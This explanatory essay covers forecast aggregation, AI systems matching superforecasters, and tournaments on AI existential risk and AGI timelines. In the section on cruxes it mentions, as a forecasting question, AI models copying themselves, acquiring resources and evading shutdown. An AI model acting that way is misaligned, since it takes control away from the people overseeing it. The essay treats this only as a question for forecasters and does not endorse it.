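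After each year, the project picked the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams of about a dozen. About 70% stayed in the top group the following year, whereas most would have dropped out if they had merely been lucky. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Some of that advantage may come from having excellent teammates, because the project selected superforecasters and teamed them up at the same time.

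### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The tournament's best-known result is that its top forecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified material. The Washington Post columnist David Ignatius published the figure in 2013, and his source was a participant in the project.

Goldstein and colleagues (2015) examined the comparison in *Assessing the Accuracy of Geopolitical Forecasts from the US Intelligence Community's Prediction Market*. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and the price as a share of that sum serves as a probability. The analysts' forecasts were the prices in such a market, which had little trading, while the Good Judgment Project's came from its best algorithm for pooling individual forecasts. The algorithm's forecasts were clearly more accurate, but the project's own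 prediction market was only about as accurate as the analysts' market.

Much of the 30% may therefore come from how each side combined its forecasts. It is still striking that volunteers reading newspapers could match people with access to secrets. The comparison provides little evidence about the assessments analysts write in their main work, because those seldom contain probabilities that anyone can score.

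### How the winning method combined forecasts

The algorithm began with a weighted average. Forecasters with better records got more weight, and so did recent forecasts, since older ones could miss the latest news. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 80%, 70% and 50%. The first two have good records and updated this week, so they get weights of 0.4 each, and the third gets 0.2. The weighted average is 0.32 + 0.28 + 0.10, or 70%.

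The algorithm then extremised the result. With p as the pooled probability and a as an exponent greater than 1, the final forecast is

P = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ].

This is the same as raising the odds to the power a. If a is 2.5, a pooled forecast of 70% goes from odds of 7 to 3 to odds of about 8.3 to 1, which makes the final forecast about 89%. A pooled 60% becomes 73%, and 90% becomes 99.6%.

Nobody in the example said more than 80%. The justification for a higher combined forecast, as in the earlier coin example, is that each person has seen only part of the evidence. If two people start from 50%, find unrelated evidence and each arrive at 70%, someone with both pieces would multiply their odds (7/3 × 7/3) and arrive at 84%. With three people the answer is 93%. An exponent of 2.5 therefore treats the crowd as having between two and three independent bodies of evidence, however many people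 are in it. If they had all read the same article and nothing else, the right exponent would be 1.

Tetlock and Gardner report that extremising helped the superforecaster teams much less, whose members had already shared what they knew. The right exponent depends on the crowd, so it has to be estimated from past questions. Moving a forecast from 70% to 89% improves the expected Brier score only if the events being forecast happen more than about 80% of the time.

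Extremising is harmful when all the forecasters share a bias. Suppose the evidence gives a project a 50% chance of finishing on time, but everyone polled works on it and says 70%. Averaging leaves the forecast at 70%, and extremising raises it to 89%. This increases the expected Brier penalty for the distortion, the squared distance from 50%, from 0.04 to 0.15. The exponent amplifies whatever moved the forecasters away from 50%, whether evidence or hope. An exponent fitted to disinterested volunteers would therefore be a poor choice for forecasts from OPEC members or a group of Texas utilities.

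### What a reader can guarantee without knowing what forecasters share

The tournament had hundreds of settled questions from which to learn the exponent, but a reader with a few forecasts and no track record for the forecasters must choose a rule for combining them without knowing how their evidence overlaps. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, asked how well such a reader can do in the worst case. They measured regret, which is how far the reader's expected Brier score exceeds that of someone who knows all the evidence and how it fits together.

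Always answering 50% guarantees a regret of at most 0.25, and without further assumptions, the reader can't guarantee a lower regret by using the forecasts. Suppose two people each see one toss of a fair coin, and the question is whether the two coins match. Each person says 50%, because seeing one coin doesn't help predict a match. Together they know the answer, but a reader who sees only their forecasts also has to say 50%, with a regret of 0.25.

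Combining forecasts works much better if one forecaster knows everything the other knows and more, even when the reader can't tell which one it is. Suppose one says 50% because she knows nothing, and the other says 0% or 100% because he knows the outcome. A plain average is then off by 25 points, for a regret of 0.0625, the worst case for averaging. Trusting the more extreme forecast can do worse, with a regret of at least 0.071, because the less informed person is sometimes the more confident one. The best possible rule, which weights the forecasts by their precision, lowers the regret to 0.0225.

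Arieli and colleagues also study forecasters who share a prior and have independent evidence (given the outcome). If the reader knew the prior odds o₀, the correct pool of m forecasts with odds o₁ to oₘ would be

odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ) / o₀ᵐ⁻¹.

A reader who doesn't know the prior can guess that it equals the average of the two forecasts. For the organisations in the first section, which forecast 10% and 60%, the guess is 35% and the formula gives 24%. This is lower than both the linear pool (35%) and the logarithmic pool (29%). The regret from this guess is at most 0.026.

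Surprisingly, adding forecasters makes the guarantee worse. Suppose ten people with independent evidence all say 70%. If they started from 50%, each found evidence for the event, and together that evidence makes it nearly certain. But if they started from 90%, they all found evidence against it, and the event is nearly impossible. The right combined forecast therefore depends heavily on the starting point, and as the number of forecasters grows, no rule that uses only their forecasts can guarantee much better accuracy than always answering 50%. This is a worst-case result, and most real questions are easier.

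The tournament's formula assumes a starting point of 50%. For an event that happens 10% of the time, a pooled forecast of 30% means the crowd has found evidence in favour, but the formula lowers the forecast to 11%. Extremising away from 10% with the same exponent would raise it to 76%.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, obtain more encouraging results by assuming that forecasters' evidence has diminishing returns, meaning that each piece adds less when others are already known. This assumption rules out cases like the matching coins. They study forecasts of quantities and measure each method's improvement over the prior as a share of the improvement possible with all the evidence. The table shows the share that each method guarantees.

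| Forecasters | One picked at random | Plain average | Average extremised from a known prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.520 | 0.596 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.412 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.314 |

Averaging is close to the best method for a reader who has only the forecasts. With five forecasters, no method that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 0.360. Extremising a forecast of a quantity means multiplying its distance from the prior by a factor greater than one. If growth has historically averaged 3% and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, their average is 1.3%, and a factor of 1.5 moves it to 0.5%. The factor that Neyman and Roughgarden recommend approaches 1.73 as the number of forecasters grows.

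No fixed extremising factor suits every crowd, because the right amount ranges from none when forecasters have identical evidence to a lot when their evidence is independent. A reader could find out how much the evidence overlaps by asking forecasters for their reasons. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) shows that reasons let later forecasters discount evidence that someone has already reported. Since explanations take effort, the paper proposes paying each expert according to how much their report improves a supervisor's prediction. The supervisor commits in advance to ignore any report without reasons. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, at least for experts who care only about the payment.

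### Prediction markets inside companies

Employees who forecast their own company's sales or launch dates do have a stake in the outcome. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied internal markets at Google, Ford and a basic-materials conglomerate they call Firm X. The markets had few traders, weak rewards for accuracy and participants who might have had motives other than accuracy. Even so, they improved on the forecasts of the companies' experts at all three firms, reducing mean squared error by as much as 25%, which is equivalent to cutting the typical error by about 13%.

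The main flaw was at Google, where the markets were too optimistic about outcomes that were good for the company. An earlier study of the same markets, by Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Zitzewitz, found that new employees tended to be on the optimistic side and that the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price rose. Given both patterns, high spirits seem a more likely explanation than a deliberate campaign for at least part of the bias. A manager trying to protect a project would have the same reason to push its price up whatever Google's shares did that day.

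Google's markets could be both more accurate and biased, because pooling many views reduces random errors but not a bias they share. Unlike a survey, a market lets a trader who spots the bias profit from it. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that experienced traders and those with better records traded against the biases, which generally shrank over time. But this correction depends on sceptics having enough to gain. An employee whose promotion depends on a launch date may care more about colleagues' confidence in it than about a small prize, and may also be able to change the date.

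### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make the kind of forecasts for which IARPA needed thousands of volunteers. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI systems on questions about future events and compares their accuracy with that of superforecasters. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the rest from data series such as share prices. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters.

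The gap closed within nine months. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which more often call for judgement about one-off events. The system searches for recent news, has several models make forecasts, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning.

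Live contests give similar results. Hindustan Times reported that on 5 September an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to the public, and that others came second and fifth. Metaculus, which runs the cup, also compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The head-to-head score is zero when the teams are equally accurate and negative when the professionals are more accurate. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, a difference between the teams that is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

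The machines have an advantage partly because they can look up so much. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. Such a system can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week.

Combining bots has the same limits as combining people. In spring, the best bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Bigger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Weak bots lowered the score, and since many bots run on the same few models, another bot often adds little new evidence. Correcting the bots' forecasts with past data works better. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, found that Platt scaling lowered bots' Brier scores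 by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a fitted number, as extremising does, and adds a fitted constant, which can remove a shared bias if it shows up in past results.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the winning project, sells superforecasters' forecasts, which can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. The AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for a forecast and takes ten minutes. Good Judgment therefore has a strong interest in customers believing that AI has not caught up with superforecasters, and the AI companies have the opposite interest.

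Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the parity announcement, mainly objects that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although the IARPA tournament had shown that teamwork helps. ForecastBench has to adjust for differences in question difficulty to compare their scores with those of today's systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself says this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to Metaculus's contests, where the professionals answer the same new questions as the bots. Good Judgment cited those contests because the professionals had been winning them "by a large margin", which is no longer true.

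A second objection is that the systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than they would have by repeating the price. Copying can therefore explain how a mediocre model gets a respectable score, but not why Cassi's system appears to have beaten the price, as the superforecasters' median also did. The evidence that either has a real edge over the market is modest, and the human result rests on 57 questions. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so the comparison between them and Cassi is fairer than the objection suggests.

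Good Judgment also says that AI models have not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, but it calls the sample small and outsiders can't check the claim. Its example from public events, a US interest-rate cut in September 2025, is weak evidence because it is a single event and the market's Brier score was less than 0.01 worse. The superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, and the market probability was a little over 90%. Good Judgment's proposal for a new contest, with questions from real decision makers, regular updates and public forecasts, is more useful because either side could win. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

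### Conditional questions

Parity holds for standard questions with deadlines a few months away. Decision makers more often want to know what will happen if they do something. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on such conditional questions. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the concept. Researchers he spoke to in November thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but would not guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. A new benchmark was in preparation.

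AI systems usually answer each question separately, so their answers may contradict each other. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) calls such contradictions the norm. Suppose a system gives a party a 40% chance of winning the presidency and, when asked separately, a 50% chance of winning both the presidency and the Senate. Together, these answers imply that if the party wins the presidency, it has a 125% chance of winning the Senate. At least one answer must be wrong, but there is no way to tell from the two answers which one to change.

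Conditional forecasts are also slow to score, because a question counts only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, 100 questions yield about ten results. A correct conditional forecast may still mislead a decision maker, because the condition may not cause the outcome. As Alexander points out, if a bad economy helps the opposition win an election, the economy may well be bad after the opposition wins, even if its victory did nothing to cause that. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying the difference between conditional forecasts and causal effects with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes.

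## Existential risk from AI: superforecasters and domain experts

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on questions such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, partly to see whether people who disagreed about them could persuade one another. Forecasters in IARPA's tournament usually learned within a year whether they had been right. Forecasts about extinction by 2100 can't be checked that quickly, and no one could score them if extinction occurred.

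### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. Next they worked in mixed teams, and finally they read another team's arguments before giving their final forecasts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to share their best evidence.

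The table gives the medians for AI. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Caused by AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups' forecasts overlapped. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, note that the middle half of the AI experts' extinction forecasts ran from 0.25% to 12%. At least a quarter of the AI experts therefore gave a lower probability than the typical superforecaster. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for other threats, such as nuclear war, but the difference was largest for AI.

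Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change the views of either the superforecasters or the domain experts. By Aumann's theorem, honest Bayesians with a common prior could not have kept disagreeing so openly.

### Scoring questions that may never resolve

A proper scoring rule can score a forecast only once the outcome is known, so for its long-run questions the tournament used a substitute proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two separate groups and asks each forecaster to predict the other group's median answer. Forecasters win larger prizes for closer predictions.

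The method relies on forecasters expecting others to work hard. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must each forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all write 0 without thinking, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all write 500 million after careful modelling. Each is an equilibrium because anyone who deviates loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always models carefully, and believe that careful modelling leads everyone to the same number, their best choice is to do it too.

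Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did resolve. Forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those under a proper scoring rule, and both groups beat a control group with no reward for accuracy. In a second study, superforecasters estimated how 13 government policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. To separate a policy's effect from the circumstances in which governments adopt it, the researchers told forecasters to assume immediate adoption with all else equal.

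One weakness is that forecasters have a reason to ignore evidence if the other group doesn't have it. To counter this, Karger and colleagues recommend large groups that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

A group that everyone expects to lean one way is harder to deal with. Karger and colleagues would recruit only people with strong records, whom others will presume to be unbiased. But if an AI expert who believed the risk of extinction was 3% had to predict the superforecasters' median, she would have done best to answer roughly 0.4%. Her prize would depend on how well she understood superforecasters, whether or not they were right.

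Such answers are also easy to misreport. The comments on *Introducing LEAP* describe a correction to the institute's later expert survey, which had reported 23% as the probability of a scenario when the figure was a prediction of the share of the panel that would choose that scenario.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

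Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. The first three rows are standard tests of language models, and the last is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
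| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, together they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models probably led to all four, so the evidence may favour the experts by something closer to the factor of two to four that a single outcome would give.

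The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The two groups' near-equal overall scores may reflect the mix of questions as much as their skill.

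The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their forecasts of long-run risk, so that accuracy gives a reader little basis for choosing between 3% and 0.38%. Even a correlation would have been hard to interpret, because individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. A rule that assumes no change would be right about extinction in every year before it happened, so its accuracy in those years would not show that the risk was low.

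The AI results suggest that the superforecasters expected powerful AI too late. Whether its earlier arrival makes extinction by 2100 much more likely depends on how dangerous it is, and the two sides disagreed about that too. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. That question is due to resolve in 2030 and will provide some evidence on the speed of progress.

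### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. In April and May 2023 the institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find what evidence would settle their dispute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

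The institute recruited 11 "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two experts), who had all put the risk of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 "concerned" experts whom it expected to put the risk above 10%. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year.

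Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change the views of one or both sides. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small convergence came mostly from outside the discussions. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the growing attention to AI risk from governments and the public. Adversarial collaborations in other fields do not reliably change minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in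 them. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave complicated answers.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap:

1. The two sides had not engaged with or understood each other's arguments.
2. They expected different developments by 2030.
3. They expected different developments in the longer term.
4. They had different worldviews, which went beyond AI.

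Misunderstanding seems unlikely to explain the disagreement, because in a final survey each side could list the other's best arguments much as that side would have put them. Sceptics argued that extinction would take many separate steps, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for the risk is mostly theoretical. Concerned participants argued that AI is progressing fast, that nobody knows how to make powerful systems reliably pursue safe goals, and that competition makes developers careless.

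### Measuring the value of a crux

The project tested whether expectations for 2030 explained the gap by generating about 250 ideas for cruxes and collecting forecasts on the most promising. It ranked these cruxes by value of information, which is the average amount that learning the answer to a question would change someone's belief, weighted by how likely each answer is.

Suppose Alice gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown. If they do, she will raise her forecast to 28%, and if they don't, she will lower it to 15.7%. These numbers are consistent, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% is about 20%.

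Her uncertainty about an event with probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is 0.5. The value of information is the expected drop in uncertainty:

H(0.20) − [0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157)] = 0.2173 − 0.2128 = 0.0045,

using logarithms to base 10. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove the whole 0.2173, so this crux is worth about 2% of a perfect answer.

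In this project, 2% was a high value. The best question for the concerned group was whether three of five named alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would halve their estimates of the risk. Its value was 2.4% for the median member. The best question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction to 5% or more, which had a value of 1.2%. Both groups would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. The question of whether AI would speed up American economic growth to 4% a year had no value for the median member of either group.

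Some events would alarm the sceptics but have little value of information because the sceptics consider them so unlikely. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to any event that would raise her forecast to 1%. If she gave it a higher chance, her current forecast would have to be above 0.1%.

### The best crux and the gap it would leave

Pairing each sceptic with each concerned participant gave 121 pairs. For 49 of them, the crux that would most reduce disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The study gives the example of two participants, referred to as Blake and Yael.

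| | Chance of the crux | Catastrophe, current forecast | If the crux happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap (points) | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

A logarithmic pool of their probabilities for the crux gives 22.2%. The expected gap after they learn the answer is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the study's own logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%.

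This convergence would come almost entirely from Yael becoming less worried if METR finds nothing. Yael herself has no reason to expect the gap to shrink. With her own 31.5% probability for the crux, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because someone who updates by Bayes' rule cannot expect her own forecast to rise or fall on average. The expected gap shrinks only if the calculation gives some weight to Blake's lower probability.

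Other cruxes would probably push the groups further apart. Both groups think the alignment researchers probably won't halve their estimates. In that case, concerned participants would worry slightly more and most sceptics wouldn't react, widening the median pair's disagreement by about 10%. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants would raise their forecasts of catastrophe, eight would lower them and four would leave them unchanged. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of danger to come.

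### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. It covered three outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The table gives median forecasts, so the forecasts for each period don't add up exactly to the totals.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
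|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

Broadening the outcome and lengthening the period affected the gap between the groups differently. The concerned group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the broader set of outcomes, it was less than five times as high by 2100 and 1.3 times as high over the whole period. In percentage points, however, broadening the outcome widened the gap from 20 to 27, and lengthening the period then reduced it to 10. The groups still disagreed sharply about extinction. The concerned group's median for AI intentionally causing it by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%.

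Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But the median year by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Sceptics thought that robots would lag behind, that some important tasks would still need people, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

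These dates reflected different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. Concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, similarly traces the dispute over existential risk to different assumptions about causes rather than different moral values.

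### Why an average does not settle the matter

An equally weighted linear pool of 0.12% and 20% gives about 10%. The logarithmic pool uses the geometric mean of the odds, which are about 0.0012 and 0.25. That mean is 0.0173, or a probability of about 1.7%, so the linear pool's estimate is about six times as high.

The logarithmic pool is again more sensitive to a very low forecast. If the sceptics had said 0.0001%, the logarithmic pool would fall to 0.05%, while the linear pool would still be 10%. Whoever recruits the panel can also largely determine the result through the mix of participants. With four sceptics for every concerned participant, the linear pool would be 4.1% and the logarithmic pool 0.35%.

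The usual reasons for choosing a pooling method don't help here. The logarithmic pool is justified when forecasters share a prior and hold separate evidence, but after two months of discussion these participants met neither condition. The linear pool needs a weight for each side, and those weights are in dispute. Cooke's method would set them using test questions, but superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well on the 38 settled questions. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% but warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

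### What each side had at stake

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded work on AI safety, paid for the adversarial collaboration. Its staff recommended or approved experts for the concerned group and suggested reading for the sceptics, who also attended a question session with the foundation. Strong influence from the funder should have raised the sceptics' forecasts, but their median moved by only 0.02 percentage points over the two months in which the institute paid them by the hour. This doesn't rule out an influence on the concerned experts, some of whom worked in a field that depends on such funders.

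Recruitment affected the size of the gap, since the institute chose people because they disagreed. In the tournament, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', whereas the collaboration's two groups differed by a factor of 170. The collaboration's figures show how far apart thoughtful people can remain, but they are a poor guide to what experts or superforecasters in general believe.

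One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that AI safety researchers have more at stake than superforecasters, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that in AI safety circles a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. Superforecasters also have reputations to protect, which are based on short-term questions where predicting little change usually scores well. A very low forecast of extinction is also safe for the forecaster, because no one would be alive to criticise it if it proved wrong.

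The institute has an interest in showing that forecasting works, and Philip Tetlock, who made superforecasters famous, co-authored both studies. Its finding that superforecasters were no more accurate than experts is more credible because it goes against those interests. Participants also cared a lot about their peers' opinions. Rosenberg and colleagues think this was probably because participants trusted their peers' reasoning, but the study could not separate this from social pressure.

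### Should governments use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters cannot justify a probability of extinction from AI with past frequencies, a reliable theory or a record of good judgement. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but they have nothing comparable for AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal similarly argues that an extrapolation from deaths AI has already caused would apply to today's systems, while people are worried about future ones.

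They also argue that track records cannot, in practice, reveal overestimates of rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million questions to show that this forecaster is worse using the logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

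That conclusion depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a test consists of 1,000 independent rare events, each with a true chance of 0.1%. About one should happen, but a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance expects ten, so the overestimate would be fairly easy to detect. The reference class problem they raise is harder, because skill at predicting other rare events may not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because its penalty for a wrong 0% is unlimited. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, a proper score rewards a forecaster for reporting the average of the range they consider possible. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should say about 0.5%, which is an honest probability. Their objection to reciprocal scoring is stronger. Because there is little evidence to find, extra effort may not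 bring forecasters closer to the truth, and now that the tournament's medians are public, future participants can copy them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument. They say governments owe the public a justification for burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, and that an unexplained probability isn't one. In their view, people who want restrictions must prove the case for them. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) replies that probabilities complement scenario planning and make forecasters accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress well. Hickman co-wrote the report on the adversarial collaboration and by then worked at Metaculus, so she had a stake in forecasting. Her point about accountability holds for forecasts of AI milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor also consider worthwhile, but much less for forecasts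 of extinction.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty weakens the case against restricting AI development as well as the case for it. They write that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a judgement about a risk they consider too uncertain to estimate.

The gap may matter little for some decisions. Even at the sceptics' 0.12%, the expected loss from extinction is about 10 million of the world's 8 billion lives. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. But the gap does matter to a government considering a halt to AI development, because giving up the benefits of AI might be justified at 20% and not at 0.12%.

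## AI capabilities: company leaders, expert panels and the record so far

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do can often be checked within a year or two, unlike forecasts of human extinction, which nobody can score. The leaders of AI companies usually predict faster progress than expert panels do. These leaders gain when investors and customers believe them, but they also see new models before anyone else.

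### Different definitions behind the dates

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", according to *Introducing LEAP*. That month Sam Altman of OpenAI said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk of xAI had just called it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying in August 2025 that a system with all of people's cognitive abilities was five to ten years away.

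The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the largest regular source of forecasts to compare with company leaders' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the panel's 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public every month. The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast AGI under the demanding definition in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens,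 the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

Those years assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 80% gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% only around 2057. (This treats the separate medians as one person's views, which is only roughly right.)

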